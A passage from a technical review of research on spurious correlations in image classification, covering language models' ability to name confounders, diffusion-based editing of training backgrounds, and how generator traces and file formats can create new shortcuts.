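Medical researchers also have to think of what else could explain an association, and for some questions several groups of experts have published lists of possible explanations. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested language models on one such case, from a heart-disease trial called the Coronary Drug Project that began in 1965. Death rates among men in the placebo group differed by 13.1 percentage points depending on how faithfully they took their pills. An inert pill is unlikely to have caused this difference, and later researchers reduced it to 2.5 points by adjusting better for other variables.

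Huntington-Klein and Murray compiled 172 variables from the trial and from three expert analyses of it. Sixty of them, such as hair loss, short-sightedness and number of children, were very unlikely to be confounders, a term used here in its narrower statistical sense. They asked directly whether each variable was a confounder. They also asked indirectly, with separate questions about whether it affected a patient's decision to take the medicine and whether it affected mortality.

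With the indirect method, the share of variables that counted as confounders rose from 60% to 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 72% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 59% to 94% for o1-preview. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, which accepted a variable if the model labeled it as statistically related to both outcomes, even without a causal effect. Almost any fact about a patient's health might meet that standard.

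The models were poor at rejecting variables. With indirect questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 80–86% of the variables that experts had selected, but also 65–74% of those they had rejected. If a list of 100 variables contained 20 real confounders, the model would accept about 17 of them and 56 of the other 80, using the midpoint of each range. A variable it accepted would have a 23% chance of being a confounder, compared with 20% for a variable picked at random from the list.

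Details that should not matter also changed the answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten repetitions of the indirect questions for only 40% of variables. Reordering the direct question's options switched 16% of variables between "never a confounder" and "always a confounder". These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the error rates are out of date. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the test on newer models.

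With direct questions, the models matched the original 1980 list well but accepted far fewer of the variables that experts added in 2016. Those additions were all later measurements of drugs and conditions already on the 1980 list, so the models may have had trouble with timing rather than with unfamiliar names. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models were repeating an outdated list. The variables that experts added in a 2024 analysis included some new subjects, such as depression, alcohol use and education, and the models accepted 53–63% of those variables.

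### Why listing is harder than recognizing

In the 172-variable test, the researchers had already named the candidate variables. A model that answered "yes" every time would have found every confounder, along with many false alarms. When a model writes its own list, it must retrieve each candidate from an enormous range of possibilities, and it stops after a certain number. If it omits depression, nobody prompts it to reconsider. A model can probably recognize most of the confounders it can list, but it may also recognize many it would never list. Recognition rates are therefore likely to overstate how well a model would propose confounders, and they can't be used to identify the ones it would omit.

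As a preliminary check, Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o and Claude an open question about which confounders people had suggested for this trial. Both replies included many from the 1980 list but were incomplete and too generic to score, even though the question named the trial and the models' training data evidently included discussions of it.

More recent work on open listing has mostly examined whether the proposals are reasonable. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each named three unmeasured confounders for each of four published studies. All the suggestions were biologically or epidemiologically reasonable. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, every model named genetic susceptibility and workplace exposures such as dust, neither of which the original study had measured.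 This is modest evidence that a model can add to a designer's list, although both risk factors were already in the medical literature. Checking whether suggestions are reasonable also doesn't show what the models left out, particularly when each could name only three confounders per study.

Letting a model continue for longer doesn't solve that problem by itself. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025), medical language models list confounders until they indicate that they can find no more, but a model with a blind spot would stop there too. The system also looks for patients whose estimates remain unstable, treats this as a sign of a missing confounder, and sends those cases back to the model.

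Counting the confounders a model misses requires a list made independently of the model. *General Purpose Versus Domain Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification*, from the company Pharos Labs, uses a list that Germany's health technology assessment institute published for multiple sclerosis treatments. It compares general language models with a specialized system that retrieves regulatory documents. The list has 28 confounders, consolidated from 160 variables, so a model's score will depend partly on how the scorers match its wording to those 28. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had matched the experts, who may have missed some confounders themselves.

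### Context that appears without being requested

Language models also name contextual features even when people ask only what an object looks like. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *BLACK SHEEP IN THE HERD*, studied methods that use a language model's descriptions of what a class looks like to help an image classifier. When asked about a mountain bike, a model listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. The researchers found that about 6% of the descriptions referred to surroundings rather than the object.

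Telling the language model to "Only focus on" the object itself and not to describe anything else barely reduced the share of spurious descriptions, from 6.06% to 5.76% averaged over several wordings and four datasets. The classifier's accuracy on classes absent from its training rose from 66.07% to 66.33%. Removing the spurious descriptions by hand raised it to 67.69%, so even a small number of them lowered accuracy.

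Instructing the model that looks at the image was no more reliable. When Hosseini and colleagues gave their multimodal models a list of the misleading cues and told them to focus on the object, Llama-3.2's accuracy on images without the strongest cue fell from 84.7% to 63.2%. Accuracy on images with the cue also fell, so the warning seems to have made the model less likely to report any object at all.

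Tian and colleagues had more success when they showed the model images. They asked GPT-4V to list everything visible in a photograph and then asked whether each item was part of the object. They also measured how much weight the classifier gave each item. They counted an item outside the object as spurious if it had more weight than the least influential part of the object. For laptops, the spurious items were the mouse, charger, coffee and worktable.

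They then trained classifiers to distinguish the object from separate images of its spurious companions, such as a laptop from a computer mouse. Averaged over 11 datasets and 11 base methods, accuracy on new classes was 77.4% when they set the weight threshold separately for each class. It was 76.2% with the most permissive fixed threshold, which let in many irrelevant items, and 74.8% with the strictest, which left out many real proxies. In this case, leaving out real proxies lowered accuracy more than including false ones.

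## Editing backgrounds and contexts in training images

Even after the mouse and the coffee are identified as confounds for laptops, a classifier still needs training photographs of laptops without them. Image generators can supply these by editing photographs already in the dataset. In some editing systems a language model chooses the new scenes, and in others people do. Some systems instead swap backgrounds between photographs without describing them.

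### How a diffusion model edits an image

A *diffusion model* is trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed into pictures. It can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided at each step by a text description. A common method called Img2Img edits an existing photograph by adding some noise to it and having the model remove that noise under a new description, such as "a bird perched on a fence". Adding more noise allows the model to change the photograph more.

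The noise is added to the bird as well as the background, so a bigger change of scene is also more likely to distort the bird. Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, illustrate this with aircraft. An edit at a strength of 0.5 changed little, while one at 0.75 changed more but gave the plane an extra engine, which would make the image a bad training example for a classifier that has to tell aircraft models apart. InstructPix2Pix, another whole-image editor, follows commands such as "put the zebra in a grassy field" and can also damage the subject.

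*Inpainting* restricts the change to one region. A segmentation model first draws a *mask*, *M*, which is 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, write the noising step as

*z*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *z*<sub>0</sub> + *M* ⊙ (√ᾱ<sub>t</sub> *z*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − ᾱ<sub>t</sub>) ε).

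Here *z*<sub>0</sub> is the original image in the compressed form the model uses, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the partly noised version at step *t*, ε is random noise, ᾱ<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the original remains, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Where *M* is 0, the formula returns the original, so masking everything except the bird repaints the background and leaves the bird unchanged.

In practice, the separation between object and background isn't perfect. When Rahat, Hossain and colleagues (2024) tried inpainting on a prairie chicken in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI*, one result had the bird's orange-red identifying ring in the wrong place. To avoid such errors, some systems paste the original object back over the finished picture.

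### ALIA and settings drawn from captions

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, automated the choice of settings as well as the editing. Their system, ALIA, first uses a captioning model to describe the photographs in a dataset. GPT-4 then summarizes a sample of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that don't mention the class. The sample is 200 captions in the paper but 20 in the published code, so that they fit into the language model's input. For CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the descriptions included "perched on a fence" and "standing on a rock". ALIA then edits the training photographs to match these descriptions, using Img2Img or InstructPix2Pix.

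ALIA removes bad edits with two filters. The first uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to discard obvious failures. The second discards any edit that a classifier trained on the original photographs labels confidently. If the label is correct, the edit probably changed too little, and if it is wrong, the edit probably damaged the animal.

The rule that discards confident mistakes is risky when the original data contain a strong proxy for the label. If the classifier recognizes waterbirds by the water, it would confidently label a gull "landbird" after a flawless edit moved it into a forest, and the filter would discard an image that training needs. On Waterbirds, the two filters together raised ALIA's accuracy only from 70.22% to 71.40%, a smaller change than the reported uncertainty of 1.85 points.

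ALIA can vary only what the captions mention. Captions usually name objects and places, and seldom mention image resolution, a camera's colour cast or a ruler at the edge of the frame. Sampling can also miss rare settings. A setting that appears in 2% of photographs has a 33% chance of appearing in a random sample of 20, compared with 98% in a sample of 200. For wildlife cameras, Dunlap and colleagues took the captions from images of the test locations, which gave ALIA information about where the classifier would be used that a designer may not have. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that ALIA is also *open loop*, meaning that it proposes settings without information about how the learner is doing.

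The captions did reveal the planted confound in Waterbirds. In Dunlap and colleagues' training set, all 874 landbirds were on land and all 265 waterbirds were on water. ALIA's seven descriptions included a bamboo forest, a tree stump in the woods, a lake with mountains and a beach. Edits based on them gave 71.40% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 63.64% for edits based on a prompt the researchers wrote. But that prompt only asked for a photo of the bird "in nature", so it is a weak substitute for one written by a designer who suspects the background. The researchers acknowledge that specialized methods do much better on this dataset.

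### How ALIA's results changed

Dunlap and colleagues released the first version of the paper on 25 May 2023. Their project page still includes an early claim that ALIA beats traditional augmentation and images generated from text by up to 15%, and often adding the same amount of real data as well.

A user then found a bug in the code for checkpointing, which saves versions of a model during training. The user was apparently Eyal Michaeli, who later retested ALIA with Fried. Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments, and one training log, *Cub2011-ALIA* (2023), shows a run from 13 August 2023 that reached 72.18% on CUB. In an undated note in their code repository, they reported that traditional augmentation now beat ALIA on CUB. They also reported that, with a ResNet-50, images generated from text alone beat ALIA on Planes, a dataset of Airbus and Boeing aircraft. They cited "various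 issues" with Planes and replaced it with Waterbirds.

The revised paper, dated 29 October 2023, gives these results for CUB:

| Added to ordinary training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.16% |
| CutMix (patches exchanged between photographs) | 69.21% |
| Images generated from text alone | 70.56% |
| ALIA | 72.17% |
| RandAugment (random rotations, colour changes and similar) | 72.89% |
| More real photographs | 73.75% |

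The body of the revised paper acknowledges that RandAugment did better than ALIA here, but the abstract still claims that ALIA surpasses traditional augmentation on fine-grained classification (telling apart closely related classes, such as bird species). The evidence for ALIA is better on the wildlife cameras, where it reached 84.87% accuracy, compared with 79.92% for edits that used the researchers' own prompt. That result depended heavily on the editor. Switching from Img2Img to InstructPix2Pix lowered accuracy to 76.23%.

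Michaeli and Fried's later tests support the less favourable reading for ordinary datasets. They added ALIA's images to traditional augmentation on five fine-grained datasets. ALIA beat the best traditional result on only one, by 0.3 points. On CUB it scored 82.0%, compared with 82.5% for traditional augmentation.

They also tested it on the Airbus and Boeing photographs that Dunlap and colleagues had dropped. In the 400 training photographs, Airbus planes could appear on roads but never on grass, and Boeing planes on grass but never on roads. Both could appear against the sky.

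| Method | Accuracy on familiar pairings | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Best traditional augmentation | 88.2% | 10.2% |
| Real Guidance (very light Img2Img edits) | 86.9% | 17.7% |
| ALIA | 84.9% | 25.1% |
| SaSPA | 81.9% | 41.5% |

ALIA more than doubled accuracy on the unfamiliar pairings, and SaSPA, Michaeli and Fried's method, raised it further. SaSPA keeps only the outlines from a real photograph and generates everything else from a description. GPT-4 is told only that the dataset shows airplanes, and it writes 100 such descriptions without using any captions. SaSPA also changes the pictures much more than ALIA does, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that a list based on general knowledge is better than one based on captions. Even SaSPA's classifier was wrong more often than right when the background was misleading, which is worse than guessing between the two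 classes.

### Pasting objects onto generated backgrounds

AGA, the system from Rahat and colleagues, uses an image generator only for the background. One model locates the object and another cuts it out. Stable Diffusion XL generates a separate background, and AGA flips, rotates or resizes the object before pasting it on.

A language model, Llama, writes the background descriptions from human-supplied options, combining one of 3 forms of instruction with one of 18 places and one of 13 times of day or year. The 702 possible combinations vary only the place and time of the scene, so Llama can add detail to a desert at dawn but cannot propose varying the camera or a photographer's signature. Its instructions also tell it not to mention the object, so that a picture of a bird, for example, does not get a second bird in the background.

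With two generated images for each original, AGA scored 85.38% on the wildlife cameras and 73.16% on CUB. ALIA's published scores are 84.87%, with an uncertainty of 1.92 points, and 72.17%. AGA's improvement over traditional augmentation depends on which paper's baseline is used. Rahat and colleagues list RandAugment at 63.92% on CUB, but its score in the revised ALIA paper is nine points higher, only 0.27 points below AGA's.

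The AGA paper reports larger gains on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where AGA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.8% to 94.6% on ordinary photographs and from 27.8% to 50.1% on sketches. These networks were trained from scratch on about 13,000 photographs, so some of the benefit may come from having more images of any kind. The paper also acknowledges that AGA sometimes places objects in unsuitable surroundings, which can reduce accuracy when habitat helps identify the species.

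### Training a network to represent the variants alike

In July 2026, Yadav and colleagues combined masked editing with a training step that directly uses the edited versions. They find and cut out the object, repaint everything around it with the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill, and paste the original object back with softened edges. They make four versions of each Waterbirds photograph, with an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest as backgrounds. They discard any version in which the detector can no longer find the bird.

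If these images were added to the training set, the background would still help predict the class, because bird and background would match 59% of the time, as in the earlier example with four copies of each image. The extra training step uses only the repainted versions, in which half of each class has a water background.

In that step, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, *z*, called its representation. Training then compares two versions of the same bird, *u* and *v*, and minimizes

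−log [ exp(sim(*z*<sub>u</sub>, *z*<sub>v</sub>)/τ) / Σ<sub>n≠u</sub> exp(sim(*z*<sub>u</sub>, *z*<sub>n</sub>)/τ) ],

where "sim" measures similarity, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ, set to 0.2, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. The loss falls when the two versions have similar representations and rises when either resembles a different bird. If one version of a gull is on a lake and the other is in a forest, the lake doesn't help to match them. One pair in three falls in the same category (two water scenes or two land scenes), and such a pair can still reward attention to the type of background.

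Afterwards the researchers train a classifier on these representations with GroupDRO, the method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on whichever group does worst.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% |
| Yadav and colleagues, same learning rate in every layer | 85.8% |
| Yadav and colleagues, no warm-up before GroupDRO | 87.7% |
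| Yadav and colleagues, no alignment step | 89.6% |
| GroupDRO on the original images | 91.6% |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on data balanced by group) | 92.3% |
| Yadav and colleagues, full method | 92.5% |

Removing the alignment step lowered the score by 2.9 points, which supports the researchers' argument that adding generated images is not enough. Without that step, their method did worse than GroupDRO on the original images alone. The full method beat GroupDRO by 0.9 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty in GroupDRO's score, and the full method needs group labels as well. Changing the learning rates, which is unrelated to image generation, caused the largest drop. None of these comparisons uses the full training procedure without the generated images, so it's hard to tell how much the new backgrounds contributed.

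Yadav and colleagues also wrote the prompts to cover the backgrounds already known to mislead classifiers on each benchmark. For a dataset in which cats appear with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, the prompts named all four objects. Such a test can show that an edit works, but not that a model would have proposed it. In a third experiment, they trained a classifier to distinguish foxes from wolves and left the two test conditions, autumn and dim light, out of the prompts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 87.4%, so the benefit extended to scenes the prompts did not mention, although DFR scored nearly the same, 87.3%.

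### Editing without describing the background

Yazdan Parast and colleagues instead keep the background and repaint the object as a member of the other class, so that a duck on a lake becomes a landbird on the same lake. They call this diffusion-driven balancing. The image generator may not have learned what distinguishes "landbirds" as a class, so the researchers first teach it a new code word for each class from 20 to 40 example photographs. They then choose training images that are easy for the original classifier, since these probably follow the spurious correlation, and repaint the object in each.

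This method repaints the object inside a mask and changes the image's label, but keeps everything outside the mask. Nobody has to describe the background, such as a lake, because all of it is paired with the new label, including details that no person or language model has noticed. If a generator could repaint malignant lesions as harmless ones, the rulers beside them would remain, so a ruler would become less useful for predicting malignancy. The method still needs the object's name to draw the mask, and it can't separate the label from a proxy inside the mask.

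Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 42.2% to 85.8% on the celebrity portraits, where the method repaints the hair and leaves the face unchanged. Average accuracy on the portraits fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied with the code word, from 93.0% with 30 example photographs to 90.3% with 40 and 88.9% with no code word. Yadav and colleagues list the method at 88.4% on Waterbirds, well below the original 93.0%.

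*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) presents AutoBackSwap, a system that separates each object from its background, fills the hole, and pastes objects onto backgrounds from other training photographs, all without text prompts. It picks a class at random and then a background from that class, so a waterbird is as likely as a landbird to receive any given scene. Apart from traces of a poor cut, this makes everything in the background independent of the label, including features nobody could have named. For Waterbirds, people had to roughly mark the object in 287 photographs to train the separation model.

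AutoBackSwap works even when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation. When all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, and GroupDRO, which had no exceptions to upweight, reached 27.6%. AutoBackSwap scored 13.1 points higher than the best earlier method, which reached 79.1% but needs an accurate mask for every image. The quality of the filling hardly mattered, and even scrambled pixels worked reasonably well.

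When the proxy is in the background, then, a designer may not need a generator's knowledge of other scenes. *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (Burg et al., 2023) supports this, finding that retrieving similar images from a diffusion model's training data improved classifiers more than generating new ones with the model. However, swapping backgrounds can't supply a scene that the dataset lacks, and someone still has to decide that the background as a whole is irrelevant.

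### When the checks on edits fail

Every generated edit may have altered the object while keeping the old label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such mistakes training can tolerate in a simplified linear model. Let *p* be the probability that the intended feature indicates the right label. Let *s* be the probability that the label is right when all the proxies left uncovered by the edits point to it. The classifier gets every group right, in images where the intended feature is intact, only if the share of accepted edits that damaged this feature is below

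δ* = (*p* − *s*)/(2*p* − 1).

Suppose *p* is 0.99. If the edits cover every proxy, *s* is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. If they miss one proxy that matches the label 90% of the time, the limit falls to 9.2%. If they miss two independent proxies of that kind, it falls to 0.2%. Missing a proxy therefore leaves it in the data and also makes bad edits more dangerous. Real networks may not follow this formula, but Alavi also found in experiments with deep networks that wrongly accepted edits could do serious damage.

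In the same model, a correct edit can lower accuracy on some images. Suppose the intended feature has a weight of 4, the background 3 and a nearby object 5. When only the object is misleading, the total is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and the classifier is right. After training on varied backgrounds, the classifier no longer uses the background, so the total falls to 4 − 5 = −1 and it is wrong. In the worst case, where the background and the object both mislead, the total rises from −4 to −1. Someone who checked only images with a misleading object and a helpful background might conclude that varying the background had been a mistake.

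Strict checking creates the opposite problem, rejecting good edits, when it relies on the biased classifier. Alavi's guarantee for trained models assumes that acceptance doesn't depend on an image's content. It covers less of the relevant change if the check tends to reject valid edits that alter the classifier's answer, as ALIA's confidence filter may do. Diffusion-driven balancing has a related weakness. It keeps a repainted image only if the original classifier's confidence in the old class falls. If the classifier relied only on the lake, its confidence wouldn't fall when a duck was repainted as a sparrow, so the method would discard a good edit. The pruning still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.3% to 93.0%, presumably because many of the discarded images were failed edits. Checking for damage to the object also misses subtler traces that editing can leave across a picture,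 and these may become proxies themselves.

The performance of Alavi's own system, PEEL, depended heavily on the quality of the edits. When it could choose from a library of exact edits built for the benchmarks, it beat methods that use group labels, both on Waterbirds and on a dataset of cars with two planted proxies. With generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

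## Generator artifacts that become new shortcuts

Image generators can introduce new proxies. A *generator trace* is a regularity that a model leaves in the data it makes or edits, such as a blurred edge or an unusual fine texture. Traces do harm when they correlate with the label or with another proxy. Generators can also get the details of a class wrong, which makes the intended feature less reliable. They can also reproduce correlations from their own training data, which can preserve the proxy a designer wanted to break.

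Stable Diffusion and similar generators use an autoencoder to compress a picture before working on it and to expand the result afterwards. This step alone leaves a trace, which may be invisible to people. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passed real photographs through three such autoencoders without generating anything new. They trained a ResNet-50 on the results and tested it on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%, but when they kept only the fine detail in the images, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%. An editor that repaints only the background of a bird photo can therefore still change the fine detail of the bird. Pasting the original bird back avoids this, but the bird and the background then have different kinds of fine detail.

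Experts can more easily see when a generated image gets the details of a class wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of the A320 often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Engines are a less reliable cue for a classifier trained on such pictures.

Dog sleds are an example of an inherited correlation. Most ImageNet photographs of dog sleds also show a dog, and classifiers trained on them fail to recognize a sled without one. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2023) tried to generate pictures of sleds without dogs using Stable Diffusion, but prompts for a dog sled usually produced dogs as well, and adding "without a dog" often made no difference. Newer generators follow prompts more closely, so this request may now work better.

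A generator that doesn't follow instructions can undo most of the benefit of adding images. Suppose 95% of 1,000 sled photographs show dogs, and a designer adds 1,000 generated images meant to have no dogs. If none of the new images have dogs, the overall share with dogs falls to 47.5%. If 80% of them do, the share is still 87.5%. A designer who knows about the dogs can run a detector and discard those images. But if the generator also puts snow in nearly every image, nobody will check for it unless they have thought of snow as a proxy for sleds.

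### A balanced dataset with a new shortcut

A trace can become part of a shortcut even when a designer has balanced the backgrounds exactly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 real photographs each of landbirds and waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of each class. The designer adds 900 synthetic landbirds on water and 900 synthetic waterbirds on land.

| Class | Real, on land | Real, on water | Synthetic, on land | Synthetic, on water |
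|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 950 | 50 | 0 | 900 |
| Waterbirds | 50 | 950 | 900 | 0 |

Each bird now appears 950 times on each background, so the background alone predicts the class no better than chance. But if a network can tell which images are synthetic, it can predict the bird that usually goes with the background in real images and the other bird in synthetic ones. This rule is correct for 1,900 of the 2,000 real images and all 1,800 synthetic ones, or 97.4% of the total. Before the designer added the synthetic images, the background alone predicted the class correctly for only 95%.

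New photographs are all real, so the rule goes back to using only the background and gets every waterbird on land wrong. Balancing stopped the background alone from predicting the label, but it made the combination of background and source a new proxy.

This problem arises when the 50% match described earlier is reached by keeping the originals and adding copies with the opposite background, but not when the originals are discarded.

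A network won't necessarily learn the combined rule. Neither the background nor the source predicts the class on its own, so the network has to detect both and combine them, while the bird itself predicts the class perfectly. Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn the combined rule in practice.

### Training on synthetic images first

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, identified this joint bias and proved that adding synthetic images can never remove it from a dataset with the usual kind of spurious correlation, because the real images stay the same and the background still predicts the class among them.

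A remedy called FFR first trains a network on synthetic images alone, with equal numbers of every combination of class and context, and then trains it on the real photographs. Because the network never sees both sources in the same stage, it gains nothing by telling them apart.

They tested FFR on two collections of faces and on SpuCo Animals, in which big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds each have a usual background. They varied the strength of the correlation from 90% or 95% up to 99.9%, and gave each method the same number of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the results for SpuCo Animals, averaged over the different strengths:

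| Training | Worst-group accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| Real images mixed with enough synthetic ones to even out the groups | 59.5% |
| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic images first, then real (FFR) | 72.6% |

Mixing in synthetic images helped considerably, so the networks weren't relying entirely on the combined rule. But FFR did 13 points better than the best mixture, and reversing its two stages lowered its score by the same amount. Some of this advantage could come from training last on the same kind of image used in the test.

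The results on synthetic test images are more specific evidence of joint bias. The network trained on evened-out groups averaged 82.5% accuracy across groups but 68.7% in the worst group, compared with 96.3% and 89.2% with FFR. Its larger gap fits Qraitem and colleagues' explanation, because a network that used the combined rule would fail on synthetic landbirds on land, which were scarce in the mixed training set.

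The second stage of FFR exposes the network to the original correlation again. Averaged over all three collections, worst-group accuracy was 70.3% with ordinary training in that stage and about 3 points higher with GroupDRO or oversampling the rare groups. Another option is to use such methods on a dataset that mixes real and synthetic images, treating the two as separate groups. This raised the average for one kind of mixture from 52.6% to 69.0%, still slightly below FFR with ordinary training. It also doubles the number of groups, and some of the real groups may have very few images.

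FFR also depends on someone naming the proxy, because its prompts specify both a class and a context. The generator then has to produce those combinations. On the faces where gender was a proxy for smiling, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% with balanced synthetic images in the first stage, but 69.6% when the synthetic images had the same correlation as the real ones. A generator that keeps adding dogs to images of sleds would move FFR's accuracy towards the lower figure.

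### Editing every group equally

Another approach gives every group the same trace. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) uses an image editor to make a male and a female version of each person while keeping the background fixed. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters that both versions are edited. They used an inpainting model to replace the people in photographs with synthetic men and women, and compared two training sets. One kept each original photograph and added an edited version with the missing gender. The other replaced each original with two edited versions, one showing a man and one showing a woman.

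Both sets make gender independent of the scene, but only the first links gender to traces of editing. Men outnumbered women by 2.3 to 1 in the test photographs. If the training photographs had the same ratio, about 70% of the images added in the first set showed women, so an image with signs of editing would more likely show a woman than a man.

To check whether models had learned this, Hirota and colleagues repainted a randomly chosen body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph, which left the true gender ratio unchanged. The table gives the ratio of men to women in the predictions of two image classifiers and two captioning models.

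| Model | Originals plus missing gender: before repainting | After | Edited images only: before repainting | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ClipCap | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Repainting a body part made all four models trained on the first set predict "woman" more often. Swin-T went from predicting three men for every woman to predicting more women than men. This is more direct evidence than the comparison between FFR and mixed training, because the trace changed while most of the photograph stayed the same. Repainting can alter predictions for other reasons, but a ResNet-50 trained only on original photographs shifted much less, from 3.5 men per woman to 3.0.

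Without the originals in training, the ResNet-50's average precision at recognizing objects was 66.0, only slightly below the 66.4 from ordinary training. As with diffusion-driven balancing, nobody had to describe the rest of the scene, but someone still had to choose gender as the attribute to balance. A model trained only on edited pictures also has to work on photographs that lack the editing trace.

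A generator may also leave different artifacts in each group even when all groups are edited equally. For example, it may paint women in brighter clothes than men, which makes bright clothing a proxy for gender. To reduce such differences, Hirota and colleagues generated 30 candidates per gender for each photograph and selected the one that best matched the prompt and the original objects and colours. Human raters judged that the objects a person held or stood near resembled the original in only 57% of the selected images, though this was far more than the 9% for images picked at random.

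### Traces from file formats

Some traces come from the way people store images rather than from the generator. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to separate real product photographs from images made by ten generators. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.09 on their test set. But the real photographs were WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEGs. Converting the synthetic test images to WebP lowered the score to 0.7254.

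To fix this, the researchers first converted only the synthetic training images. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted files but caught only 24.7% of synthetic images in their original format. It had apparently learned to recognize the conversion. Giving both classes the same final conversion improved the score on original files by 0.176 on average. Simple measurements of pixel patterns could still partly separate the two classes, because a shared final conversion doesn't erase all traces of earlier processing.

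A designer who adds edited images to a training set can make the same mistake by saving them in a different format or size from the originals. Processing both sets identically can help prevent this. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) cropped, resized and adjusted the brightness of real and generated scans in the same way so that these steps couldn't reveal the source. Among the scans it could interpret, GPT-5.5 could then tell filtered synthetic scans from real ones only 57.73% of the time. A network trained on the scans might still find differences that GPT-5.5 missed. The synthetic scans clearly helped one of the three classifiers tested, raising its accuracy by 1.02 points.

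### Real photographs as a baseline

Even after traces of the generator are removed, a designer might do better with the photographs it was trained on than with generated images. Geng and colleagues compared the two using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on either generated images or real ones retrieved from LAION-2B by searching for the class names.

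On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 64.9% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised it to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. Across all five datasets in the study, retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones.

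To find out how much of the gap came from traces, Geng and colleagues edited the retrieved photographs with Img2Img, which at moderate strengths adds traces but preserves the content. Any amount of editing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly broader, edits had little effect until they were fairly strong. Even heavily altered aircraft photographs were better for training than fully generated ones. Traces therefore explain part of the gap, and differences in content, such as the wrong engines, explain some of the rest.

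The theoretical argument behind the comparison is the *data processing inequality*. Let *W* be the facts a classifier needs to learn, *X* the photographs that trained the generator, and *Y* the generated images. If *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*, then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Generated images can't contain more information about aircraft than the photographs they derive from, just as a photocopy can't show more than the original page.

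The inequality limits less than it may seem to, because it compares the generated images with the generator's training data, not the designer's. A designer with only 4,795 bird photographs could still learn a great deal from a generator trained on LAION-2B. A learner also may not be able to extract all the information in *X*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can increase the information available to a learner with limited time, even though it can't increase the total.

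The inequality also assumes that no other information enters the process. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that checks by outside verifiers and feedback from environments can add information. A prompt can also add information. When a designer or a language model asks for a gull in a forest, the request supplies the knowledge that a gull in a forest is still a waterbird, so the generator doesn't need to have learned it.

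Another reply is that generators can combine things that never appear together in their training data. Retrieval can't return a photograph that doesn't exist, but a generator that has seen both gulls and forests might combine them. Geng and colleagues suggest this is the most promising use of generated images, though they did not test it. But the difficulty with rare combinations described earlier also applies, as the dog sled example shows.

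### Results with newer generators

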